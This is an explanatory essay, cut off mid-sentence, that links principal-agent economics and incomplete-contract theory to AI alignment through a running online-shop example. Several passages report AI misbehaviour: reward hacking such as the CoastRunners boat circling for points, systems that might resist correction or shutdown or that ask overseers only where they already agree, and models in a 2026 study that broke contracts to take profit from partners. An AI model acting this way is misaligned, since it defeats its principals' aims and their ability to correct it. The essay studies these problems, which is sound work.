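# AI agents that follow narrow instructions and the broader aims of the people they serve

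## What instructions, intentions and aims are

In economics and law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A lawyer acts for a client, and managers act for a company's shareholders. In the past few years, people have also begun to give work to AI assistants, which take a request in ordinary language and carry out a series of steps to fulfil it. In all these relationships, the principal's instruction sets a limited task but mostly leaves out the reasons for wanting it done. An agent who does exactly that task may serve those reasons, fail to serve them, or work against them.

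Economists study the difficulty in terms of incentives and incomplete contracts (agreements that do not cover every situation that may arise). Legal rules govern what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. AI researchers treat the difficulty as part of the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

### One instruction and four outcomes

An instruction is a request to do something. The intention behind it is the outcome the principal has in mind when making the request. The broader aim is the goal the principal wants that outcome to serve. This goal is usually more distant, and the principal seldom states it in full.

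Suppose the owner of an online kitchenware shop has 400 unanswered customer messages on Monday and tells her assistant to halve that number by Friday. She intends 200 customers to get a reply that deals with what they wrote. Her aim is for customers to come back and buy again. Deleting 200 messages would satisfy the wording of the instruction but not her intention. Answering the 200 easiest messages, the ones about opening hours and delivery charges, would satisfy both. But it would serve her aim poorly, because nearly everyone with a broken kettle or a missing parcel would still be waiting, and she is about to lose those customers.

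Whether people return to a shop also depends on prices and competitors, so the most the assistant can do for the aim is to make their return likelier. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Customers are likelier to return | Customers are no likelier to return |
|---|---|---|
| 200 messages or fewer wait on Friday | The assistant takes the complaints first, then clears routine questions with short, accurate replies. 190 messages remain. | The assistant answers the 200 easiest messages. Every complaint remains. |
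| More than 200 wait on Friday | The assistant spends the week tracing parcels and arranging the replacements that shop policy allows. 260 messages remain, but the customers with complaints stay. | The assistant guesses at delivery dates. Customers write back to object, and 430 messages remain. |

On Friday the owner can count messages but not yet returning customers. If she looks only at the message count, the two outcomes in the top row will look the same to her for weeks, and the assistant who traced the parcels will seem to have failed.

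### The agency problem

Economists have usually located the trouble in the agent's motives. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them, and in doing so hand over some power to decide. If both sides look to their own advantage, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. The principal can spend money to narrow the gap. Jensen and Meckling called this spending monitoring costs, and included in it budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as plain watching. The agent can also spend, on guarantees not to harm the principal or to make good any harm; these are bonding costs. Some gap remains even when both sides have spent as much as is worth spending, and the money value of what the principal still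 loses is the residual loss. Hence:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Suppose the shop owner hires a student to answer the messages. The owner might read every tenth reply before it goes out, which is monitoring. The student might agree to forfeit an hour's pay for each reply that draws a complaint, which is bonding. A few customers will still leave over a lazy answer, and the lost business is the residual loss. Reading every reply would shrink that loss but would also take up the week the owner was trying to save, so she is probably best off accepting some lazy answers. Jensen and Meckling thought the problem was entirely general, with agency costs arising in universities, cooperatives, government bureaus and even the co-authoring of their own article.

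Laziness and self-interest do not explain everything in the table, because an assistant who wanted only to please the owner could still answer the 200 easiest messages. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) contrasts AI alignment with the economic theory of principals and agents. Economic theory starts with an agent whose goals already differ from the principal's and looks for incentives to bring the agent's conduct into line, whereas the problem in AI alignment is how to give an agent goals that lead to what the principal wants. (Korinek and Balwit call an AI system an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, a definition they admit is shallow.) The paper also stresses that an agent needs freedom of action to be useful, which economic theory tends to overlook. The principal is paying for the agent's knowledge and judgement, but the freedom to use them also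 lets the agent do damage when its goals are wrong.

Korinek and Balwit divided the process into steps, each of which can fail. The principal has to work out her own goals, convey them to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn them into suitable actions. Conveying fails when a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his brother Jonathan, and it wakes his boss. Working out the goal fails when a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise user engagement and is dismayed that it also increases political polarisation. In 2022 they expected AI systems to struggle with the common sense that "call Jon" requires. Current assistants handle such ambiguities far better, so more of the remaining difficulty lies in working out the goal. If the shop owner made a mistake, it was at that step, where she used a count of messages as a measure of her customers' goodwill. An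 assistant that understood and executed her request perfectly would still be acting on that choice.

### Six things an AI could be aligned with

Even an agent with no interests of its own needs something to guide its actions, and "what the principal wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020) listed six candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mostly with one person and one AI agent in mind. The last column applies each to the shop.

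| Target | What the agent does | What the shop's assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the principal tells it to do | Bring the count down to 200 by any means, deletion included |
| Expressed intentions | What the principal intends it to do | Send 200 real replies |
| Revealed preferences | What the principal's behaviour shows she prefers | Copy the owner's habit of answering trade buyers first and complaints last |
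| Informed preferences | What the principal would want if she were rational and informed | Put complaints first, as the owner would if she knew how much custom they cost her |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the principal | Also urge the owner to stop answering messages at midnight |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Warn every buyer of a faulty kettle, at the shop's expense |

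Neighbouring rows often lead to the same action, but the cases that matter are those in which they lead to different ones. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, though it wasn't what he meant. Gabriel's modern example is an AI agent that had learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

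Intentions are also an imperfect guide. People sometimes form them on bad information or intend harm, and a fast AI system may face choices about which nobody has formed an intention. Behaviour is another source of evidence, but it can differ greatly from intention. The shop owner may sincerely mean to deal with complaints promptly while her sent folder shows that she never does. Inferring goals from behaviour is also unreliable, because many different sets of goals would explain the same conduct equally well, and everyday conduct reveals little about what a person would want in an emergency.

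People's revealed preferences differ from their informed ones when they choose something without knowing that it harms them. Gabriel also takes from the economist Amartya Sen the point that people who have lived with deprivation may come to want less than they would otherwise. Informed preferences can also differ from interests. Following David Hume, Gabriel notes that a person could know all the facts, reason faultlessly about means, and still want something ruinous. Interests differ from values in the case of theft, which is wrong but may well benefit the thief.

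Gabriel favoured principles that combine these rows, leaving people free to direct an AI within limits that protect others. He thought choosing fair principles was the harder problem, because people disagree so much about morality. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to use, and proposes defining them as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things but a poor target in themselves. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that researchers still use the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

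Gabriel's list has no separate entry for the broader aim, which overlaps with two of his categories. The shop owner's aim is close to her expressed intentions, because she would state it if asked. But she might revise it if she learned, for instance, that some of her regular customers return so much that she loses money on them, and to that extent it is also like an informed preference. In a note, Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which people leave partly blank and fill in as they go. On this view, an instruction is one part of such a plan, and the agent has to guess the rest.

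AI companies now ask their models to do some of this guessing. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a person's immediate desires from their final goals and from background standards that they might never think to mention. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. Someone who asks for a fix to one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. It also should not switch to another programming language, even though nobody ruled that out.

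### What makes an instruction narrow

People call an instruction narrow for different reasons. It may cover few matters: the shop owner mentioned messages and left out refunds, stock and the state of her website. It may look only a short way ahead, in her case to Friday. Or it may describe the goal coarsely. A message is either answered or unanswered, and on that measure a careful reply and a stock phrase are worth the same. (A near deadline in an instruction is also a different thing from an agent that cares only about the near future.)

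These properties vary independently. "Look after the shop until Friday" covers almost everything for a few days, while "Renew the web address every January" covers one small matter for as long as the shop exists. "Make our customers happy" has no deadline and leaves out hardly anything, but it is very coarse, since happiness might mean passing pleasure or satisfaction with life as a whole, an ambiguity Korinek and Balwit also point out. Fixing one kind of narrowness can therefore leave the others in place. If the shop owner moved her deadline to Christmas but kept the same count, the assistant would just have more time to send stock phrases.

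A narrow instruction is also different from a narrowly capable agent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts early versions of Siri and Alexa, which used narrow AI for tasks such as classifying users' requests, with assistants that plan and execute sequences of actions for a user across one or more domains. A simple auto-reply program that sends every customer the same three lines cannot discover that the owner cares about repeat business. A general assistant can read the order history, see which customers are angry, and work out why an owner might want her inbox under control. If it then sends everyone the same three lines, lack of ability is a poor explanation. The reason must be how it read the instruction, what it thought it was allowed to do, or what its training rewarded.

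### Who the principals of an AI assistant are

The shop owner has been the only principal so far, but today's AI assistants commonly have three: the company that trained the model, the business that built a product on it, and the person using the product. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls them Anthropic, operators and users, and asks Claude to trust them roughly in that order, though not as a strict hierarchy. OpenAI ranks instructions similarly in its *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, but calls the businesses that build on its models "developers". OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

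When an assistant has several principals, instructions and aims can diverge in more than one place. Users often cannot see what the business has told the assistant, and OpenAI warns that their goals may not match those of the business. Businesses also give instructions without reasons. Anthropic imagines an airline that forbids its customer-service assistant to discuss the weather, and expects Claude to comply as a new employee would, on the assumption that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays. The relevant aims are those of the principals, not whatever the model thinks best for the world. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

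A person's role depends on how they take part in the conversation. If the shop owner pastes her customers' messages into a general-purpose assistant, she is the user and the customers are outsiders. Anthropic wants Claude to be considerate towards such people without representing their interests, and to treat any instructions in their messages as information, so a customer who writes "refund every order from last week" has not given the assistant a command. If the owner instead puts the assistant on her website to talk with customers directly, she becomes the operator and each customer becomes a user, with some entitlements she cannot override.

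This matters more as assistants do more work unsupervised. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) notes that Claude has taken on longer and more independent work over the past year, and adds controls for when it takes physical actions autonomously. Anthropic's products already let Claude operate a web browser, fill in forms and carry out multi-step programming tasks, and it can direct other copies of itself. An assistant like this, with access to the shop's inbox and order records, could send 200 replies overnight. By the time the owner read the first reply, her customers would have the rest, and OpenAI counts sending an email among the actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

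## Why instructions leave gaps and who decides in them

The shop owner could try to protect herself by telling the assistant in advance how to handle refunds, lost parcels, threats to sue and customers who write in Portuguese. If she could cover every case, she would have what economists call a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this as an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The agent would never need to work out the principal's aims, because the action with the highest reward would also be the one the principal wanted.

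### Why nobody writes the complete contract

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts affect the right answer to a message, such as whether the item is in stock, under guarantee or a gift. Those facts combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. To cover them all, the owner would have to choose a reply for each combination in advance, though most would never come up. Writing those rules would take her longer than answering the 400 messages, so it makes sense for her to leave out the unlikely cases.

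Other cases are missing from instructions because nobody thought of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. The gaps in this agreement show only when a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties never meant that the seller would have to deliver after a hurricane or that the buyer would have to pay for rotten peas, but they didn't write that down.

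Some things are hard to write into a contract even when both sides have them in mind. The owner may want warm replies to regular customers and recognize warmth when she reads it, but she could not define it precisely enough for a judge to decide whether a student had earned a bonus for it. Economists call such things non-contractible. A term can also cost more to enforce than it is worth, because the parties may dispute it and the court may misjudge it.

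People leave gaps on purpose, too. They may expect to know more in six months and plan to renegotiate then, or they may prefer to leave a question to a judge who will have seen what happened. Silence can also be tactical. A landlord who knows that the cellar floods won't propose a clause about flooding, because that would reveal the problem and lower the rent. Sometimes the parties leave out a term they could easily enforce, because paying for the one thing they can measure would draw effort away from the rest of the work.

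A decision that is very hard to describe in advance may be easy to describe once it comes up. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, base their theory on this difference. A power station that buys from the coal mine next door cannot list every impurity that might cause trouble in its boiler, but if the problem turns out to be ash, one sentence is enough to describe it. Likewise, the shop owner would never have thought to write a rule about a teapot that arrived engraved with a stranger's name. If the assistant asks her about it on Wednesday, she can answer in a few words, though the question interrupts her and the customer has to wait a short time.

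### Simon's model of employment

A principal who cannot yet describe a task can pay for the right to specify it later. The economist Herbert Simon modeled this arrangement mathematically in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). In a sales contract, the two sides agree on a task and its price, whereas in an employment contract they agree on a wage and a range of tasks from which the employer later chooses. Simon used the model to work out when both sides would rationally prefer employment and what limits they would place on the employer's authority.

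Suppose the shop owner hires a student on Monday to work on Friday. Answering messages and packing parcels are equally likely to be the urgent job that day. The urgent job will be worth $300 to her and the other $100. Answering messages costs the student $90 in effort, and packing costs $110. If they sign a sales contract for messages, the work is worth $200 to her on average, which leaves a gain of $110 to share after the student's $90. Under an employment contract, she always gets the urgent job done, which is worth $300, and the student's average cost is $100. The gain rises to $200, and a wage of $150 would give the student $50 of it.

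If the student has a bad back, packing might cost $350. The owner pays the same wage whatever she orders, so she still orders packing whenever parcels are urgent, and the average gain falls to $300 − $220 = $80, less than the sales contract offered. The student should therefore agree to take orders about messages but not parcels. In *Submitting to Authority*, Wernerfelt (2025) summarizes Simon's condition similarly, saying that workers accept orders for fixed pay when they are roughly indifferent between the tasks the agreement covers.

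Many real jobs don't meet that condition. Wernerfelt quotes an advertisement for a secretary at MIT whose duties included helping with "conference and event planning", which might mean booking a few hotel rooms or travelling. His explanation is that the worker can object, and the boss can insist, only a limited number of times. Suppose one order in ten is very burdensome for the worker, and three orders in ten matter enough to the boss to be worth doing anyway. Over 100 orders, the worker may object ten times, and the boss may insist on three of those ten. Neither can check whether the other is telling the truth, but a worker who objects to an easy task has one fewer objection left for a very burdensome one later. The arrangement depends on a steady flow of orders because the quotas are right only on average.

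*Employee or Contractor?* (Raith, 2023) disputes the idea that employment adapts better to new needs than contracting. An independent computer specialist will also work on the database instead of the website if the client needs that this week. The difference is that the contractor can decline or ask for more money, whereas the employee has already promised to be available at an agreed wage. In Raith's model, no court will make an employee obey, and the employer's only sanction is dismissal. The employer therefore has to pay somewhat more than is needed to compensate the employee for the work, so that the job is worth keeping.

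An AI assistant fits Simon's condition easily. It takes almost any order within its range for a flat fee, and writing apologies is no more of a burden to it than writing invoices, or at least doesn't raise the price. That suits an owner who can't predict what she will need later in the week, but it also removes a check on her orders. A student told to write 200 separate apologies would probably object and ask whether a notice on the website would do, and the owner might realise that it would.

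### Who decides when the terms run out

Simon's employer can choose the task, but an instruction such as "answer the messages" leaves just as many gaps when it is given later. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman came to ask who has the right to decide matters that a contract leaves out. They called this right residual control and concluded that owning an asset means having this right over it. In their simplest example, a publisher has contracted for a certain number of copies of a book and then wants more. The contract doesn't provide for a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides.

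The owner of the press can charge for saying yes, and people who expect that charge change their plans much earlier. In the example of the power station and the mine, coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to dig, and a vague contract may allow it. The mine can then demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because the station was built next door and has no good alternative. Hart points out that a station that foresees this may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. It could instead buy the mine, order the cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refused. But as an employee, the mine manager would need permission to try out her ideas, and her boss may take the profit from them, so she would probably have fewer.

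Grossman and Hart put this trade-off into a model with two managers. Early on, each makes an effort that no contract can specify. Later, a decision falls due that the contract left open. The managers bargain over it, reach the choice that is best for them jointly, and split the gain from agreeing equally. Each manager's return on a little more effort is then:

return on effort = ½ × (its worth under the agreed decision) + ½ × (its worth if talks had failed)

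The managers would put in the right amount of effort if they gave full weight to the agreed decision. Instead, they give half the weight to what would happen if negotiations broke down. Negotiations never do break down, but whoever holds control would decide the outcome if they did. If the open decision matters a great deal to one manager and hardly at all to the other, the first should hold control. If it matters to both, control should go to the manager whose efforts that the contract doesn't specify add more to the joint result.

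In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) describe a tycoon who values gourmet meals on a yacht at 240. The chef must first spend 100 learning to cook them, and the skill is useless anywhere else. Nobody can write a long-term contract, so afterwards the people whose consent is necessary divide the 240 equally. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon, expects 240/3 = 80, and doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns it, the chef needs only the tycoon, since another skipper is easy to find, so the chef expects 240/2 = 120 and learns. In a second version of the example, the skipper can also spend 100 studying the history of the islands, which adds another 240 to the trip's value.

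| Owner of the yacht | Chef's return | Skipper's return | Who spends the 100 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 80 | 120 | Skipper only | 140 |
| Chef | 120 | 80 | Chef only | 140 |
| Tycoon | 120 | 120 | Both | 280 |

Giving the tycoon control of the yacht does the most good, even though he makes no effort. Nobody can gain anything without him, so if he also owns the yacht, the others have one fewer person to bargain with. The rule that gives control to the people whose efforts matter more should therefore also favour people who are indispensable.

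The shop owner is in much the same position as the tycoon, because the replies are valuable only if they serve her business. Hart and Moore reduce residual control to the power to keep other people away from an asset, and she has that power as long as she can cut off the assistant's access to her inbox. But this control is blunt. The assistant settles dozens of small open questions while she sleeps, when her formal right to settle them herself is of little use.

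An agent can do harm without breaking any term of its contract by acting where the contract leaves gaps. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on American prisons that private companies run for the government. The contracts cover food, hygiene, health care and recreation in detail, but leave the use of force and the quality of the guards largely open. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards who handle violence badly. The three thought the case for private operation was weak for maximum-security prisons and stronger for halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem and new ideas matter more. They cited some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

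Hart admits a weakness in the theory. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that two fully rational parties could design a contract that makes them tell the truth, so they would not need ownership. Suppose the station pays more when the mine's costs are higher, and the manager claims that a ton costs her $80 when it costs $60. The station can challenge her claim. She then pays a fine to a third party and receives an offer to sell at $70. If she accepts, she reveals that she lied, because she would lose money at that price if her cost were really $80, and the station collects the fine. If she declines, the station pays a fine for a false accusation. Because she foresees all this, she tells the truth from the start. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way. He infers that people are not fully rational, although his own earlier models assumed that they were. Contracts do stay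 incomplete, and the puzzle is only about why.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, carried this theory over to AI. They had in mind systems that learn from a reward function, a rule that gives a score to each action in each situation. The score is supposed to track what people value, just as a contract's payments are supposed to track what the principal values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for errors in rewards:

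| Contracts between people | Reward functions for AI systems |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every case | The designers cannot think of every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Engineering and design cost too much |
| No court could verify the matter | No known method could teach the matter |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
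| The parties leave disputes to a judge | The designers leave disputes to a third party |
| One side keeps quiet for its own advantage | The designers hide data from the system to improve its learning, or the system acts to keep its present reward |

The last row fits least well, because designers do not negotiate with a machine over its reward. The other rows fit well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should aim for the best incomplete reward, as contract theorists aim for the best incomplete contract. The developer of the shop's assistant trained it on rewards that could not cover everything, and the owner then gave it an instruction that covers even less.

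One remedy in contract theory is to sell the firm to the agent. The student might pay the owner $700 for the week and keep all the profit from returning customers. Each customer lost over a careless reply would then cost the student money, so the owner wouldn't need to define a careful one. Few employers do this because the student must have $700 to spare and be willing to risk it. An AI needs no savings, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for it, a reward that includes the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs on a social network might also gain or lose reward depending on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the offence it caused probably hurt the company on measures like these.

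The suggestion to sell the firm to the machine is only partly practical. Taken literally, it means giving the machine the true human utility function, but the problem arose because nobody can write that function down. A looser version is to add more measures, but these arrive late and are very noisy. For example, one vile label barely changes a year's advertising revenue. An assistant that "owned" the shop's profits would look after returning customers, but it would have no reason to warn a tourist, who is unlikely to return, about a faulty kettle.

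Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on a different idea, which they illustrate with an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When someone later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks it over because nothing in the reward concerns vases. A person paid per box, with no mention of vases, would walk around it.

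The written terms are the same in both cases, but law and custom add implied terms to the person's contract. One of them is that a carrier should not smash things on the way. A carrier who ignores it may lose the job, have to pay for the vase, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Both parties know this when they make the contract, so the principal can leave a great deal out without much worry. Implied terms also protect the carrier. If the principal locks her out of the building, nobody will read the contract as requiring her to finish the job.

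Adding a rule about vases, or a general rule against disturbing the room, would not be enough. The person carrying the boxes may have a deadline she cannot meet without breaking the vase. The boxes may hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the patients may believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A competent person works out what the community around her would condemn, and in hard cases she can ask a lawyer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to have that skill, whatever the local norms are. They distinguish it from learning an individual's preferences, because norms belong to a group and arise from how its members react to one another.

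Under their proposal, the system must predict which actions people would judge wrong and count that judgement against taking them. Language models have made the prediction much easier than it looked in 2018. A current assistant will give a sensible account of the vase, the trauma patients and the angry gods if asked. But those answers don't show whether it gives such judgements enough weight when it has something to gain by ignoring them.

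### Whether incentives apply to an AI

An AI has no wages or reputation to lose, as the carrier does. The obvious objection to the whole analogy is that contract theory studies people who want things for themselves, whereas a designer gives an AI its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection and reply that the designer can give the AI only the goal in the reward function. Wherever that goal differs from what people value, the human and the machine are in a game in which each does well by its own measure, sometimes at the other's expense. They call such a system "weakly strategic". It doesn't have to be cunning, and the boat that circled for points is an example, since it scored well without doing what its designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reserve the term "strongly strategic" for systems that might resist correction or shutdown, and admit that their suggestions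 for those systems are speculative.

One speculative idea is to treat a system's requests for help as a signal of good alignment. A badly aligned system loses more from correction than a well aligned one, because correction moves it further from what it would have done, so a willingness to consult people might show that a system is well aligned. Counting the requests wouldn't be enough, since a crafty system could ask only about matters where it already agreed with its overseers. Another idea comes from contract renegotiation, where a party must receive something for giving up an old contract. A powerful system might likewise need some inducement to accept a new reward, unless its designers had left it uncertain about the reward from the start, which would give it a reason to welcome correction.

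The reply shows that interests can conflict, but not that pay or penalties would align them. Raith's employee obeys because the job is worth keeping. If the shop owner cancels her subscription, the assistant loses nothing it has been shown to value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that fines and lost business are hard to transfer to a machine. They think guilt and shame have a closer counterpart in a penalty that the system itself assigns to any action it expects people to condemn. Even among people, pay may explain less than economists suppose. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, complained that economic accounts of organisations leave out authority, coordination and identification (roughly, members adopting the organisation's goals as their own). If he was right, the lack of a wage is a smaller difference between an AI and a good employee than the objection implies.

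Two studies from 2026 tested language models more directly. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two models on 60 tasks of the kind people give personal assistants. Prompts that described incentives had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources the model received, such as computing effort, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats such allocations as the equivalent of pay and promotion, arguing that an incentive is real only if the agent uses it in making decisions. But more computing can improve a model's performance without the model responding to an incentive. Su also simulated thousands of tasks and found large benefits from a full incentive scheme, but the simulated agents responded to incentives because Su had programmed them to. The paper is careless about the difference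 between these simulations and the trials with language models, and in one passage describes all its evidence as simulation.

Sajja, Zimmermann, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested whether models keep agreements. In ContractSim, one model plays a customer and another a catering supplier. They negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several simulated weeks while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. The researchers translate each contract into a set of permitted courses of action. A contract is incomplete if it leaves several courses open, or if events make every permitted course impossible.

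The models negotiated well when little could go wrong, but when a lot could, they often agreed to terms they could not fulfil or that left one side worse off. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models seldom added clauses for particular contingencies unless prompted to, even where such clauses would have improved the contract. So language models leave the same gaps in contracts as people do, and apparently leave more of them than they need to.

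The models behaved worse after signing, breaking the contract in 16% to 90% of episodes, depending on the model and setting, and taking extra profit from partners who were keeping their side. Making the contracts easier to fulfil hardly helped. When the researchers told the models not to break agreements, or described institutions that gave them a reason to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models' profits also fell considerably.

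This is compatible with Su's finding that incentives in a prompt do nothing, because the experiments measured different things. Su tested whether words could make a model succeed at a hard task, while Sajja and colleagues tested which of two things a model would do when it could do either, and found that words made a great difference. The models in the second study broke promises to a trading partner while earning more for their own side, which some principals would call good service. The basic game also had no courts, repeat business or reputation to lose, so a purely self-interested person might have cheated as well.

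The result still gives reason to doubt that AI systems will supply implied terms themselves. "Keep the agreements you make" is about as basic as implied terms get, yet the models did much better when it was written down. Sajja and colleagues suggest that institutions may have to reward either the agents for cooperating or the developers for building cooperation in. Developers are easier to influence because they can lose customers and courts can fine them.

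## When doing the stated task well harms what was left unstated

An employer who cannot describe a whole job can still pay for the part she can count. The shop owner, for example, might offer the student 50 cents for each message answered. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that such an incentive can be worse than none. They wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage, even where the employer has good measures of output and the workers would respond strongly to a bonus. Economists had mostly studied a different drawback of bonuses: people dislike pay that depends on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that most jobs contain several tasks, and that a bonus for one of them changes how much of the others gets done.

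### Why a small bonus can be worse than none

Suppose the student has two tasks, answering messages and tracing lost parcels, and the owner can count only the messages. An hour of either task is equally tiring, and the student is content to work 20 hours a week for a flat wage. The wage gives him no reason to prefer either task, so he divides his hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus of even one cent per message, the student will spend all his hours on messages. If the shop can't survive without someone tracing parcels, it will then fail. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the count is accurate and the student doesn't mind risk.

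Usually a bonus draws away only part of the other work. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then comes down to this:

best bonus = worth of one more unit of the counted task − (worth of a unit of the uncounted task × units of it that the extra work displaces)

Suppose an hour spent on messages is worth $10 to the owner and an hour spent on tracing is worth $15. If each extra hour on messages displaces 36 minutes of tracing, the best bonus for messages is 10 − 0.6 × 15 = $1 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$5, and the owner would do better to discourage work on messages. Work on messages might also make tracing easier, for example if a student who reads the complaints learns which courier keeps losing parcels. The displacement is then negative, and the bonus should be more than $10.

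Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested that employers put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, so that a strong incentive in the first job doesn't draw effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. This is simple to do with AI. The owner can run one assistant on routine questions and another on complaints, and set a speed target only for the first.

The argument applies to any agent that shifts its effort towards whatever someone counts, even if the agent, like an AI assistant, has no use for 50 cents. Rewards in training can cause this shift, and perhaps so can an instruction that stresses a number.

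### The angle between the measure and the aim

The harm a bad measure does depends on how it differs from the aim. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. The version below leaves out risk and is close to one the economist Robert Gibbons has used.

The agent chooses how much to do of each of two actions, written as a pair a = (a₁, a₂). The principal values the result at f·a, which is short for f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The instruction rewards it at g·a, with strength b. Effort costs |a|²/2, or half the sum of the squares, so each further unit is harder than the last. The agent therefore maximises

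b(g·a) − |a|²/2

For each action, the agent goes on until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at a = bg. The surplus, meaning the value to the principal minus the cost of the effort, is then

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

This is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|², and there it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). An agent who cared directly about what the principal values would choose a = f and produce a surplus of |f|²/2, the most anyone could attain. Dividing one by the other gives

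share of the attainable surplus kept = (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows.

In the shop, the first action might be clearing messages and the second looking after customers. The owner values both equally, so f = (1, 1) and the attainable surplus is 1. One possible measure, g = (1, 0), gives credit only for clearing messages. Under another, g = (1, −0.5), looking after customers counts against the student, because a helpful reply takes longer and tends to bring a further message.

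| Measure g | Strength b | Actions a | Value to the owner | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, the best | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.4, the best | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

The first measure keeps 50% of what was attainable and the second keeps 10%, with the student dismissing a few customers. At full strength, the second measure leaves the owner and student, taken together, worse off than if nobody had done anything.

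Pursuing the instruction can help only if f·g is positive, meaning that the work it calls for also serves the aim on balance. Even then, the surplus turns negative once b exceeds twice its best value, a threshold of 0.8 for the second measure. If f·g is zero or negative, the best value of b is zero.

The two arrows describe the effects of the agent's own actions, and past records can be misleading about those effects. Every January the shop's inbox empties and its customers calm down because Christmas is over. Short queues and contented customers therefore appear together in the owner's spreadsheet, but the owner can't infer from this what happens when a student shortens the queue on purpose.

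A second measure helps if it points in a different direction. If the owner could reward care itself, h = (0, 1), she could combine it with the bad measure. Using g at strength 1 and h at strength 1.5 gives (1, 1), which is exactly what she values, and restores the whole surplus. She couldn't measure care, though. She might use a rough substitute such as customer ratings, but then Baker's other property matters, since noisy ratings would make the student's pay depend on luck.

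This model is limited in what it can show about AI because the loss in it comes entirely from the student's effort. The bad measure still produces more value at full strength than at b = 0.4 (0.5 against 0.2). If effort is almost no burden to an agent, the model gives it no reason to hold back once f·g is positive. Working harder can damage the aim itself only if something other than effort is in limited supply.

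### Qualities that no evaluation covers

In Wang and Huang (2026), *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, what runs out is the agent's budget of effort. The paper is about reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its principal wanted. It starts from four premises: work has at least two qualities, the evaluation covers fewer of them than there are, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited. The agent then acts as if it gave each quality this weight:

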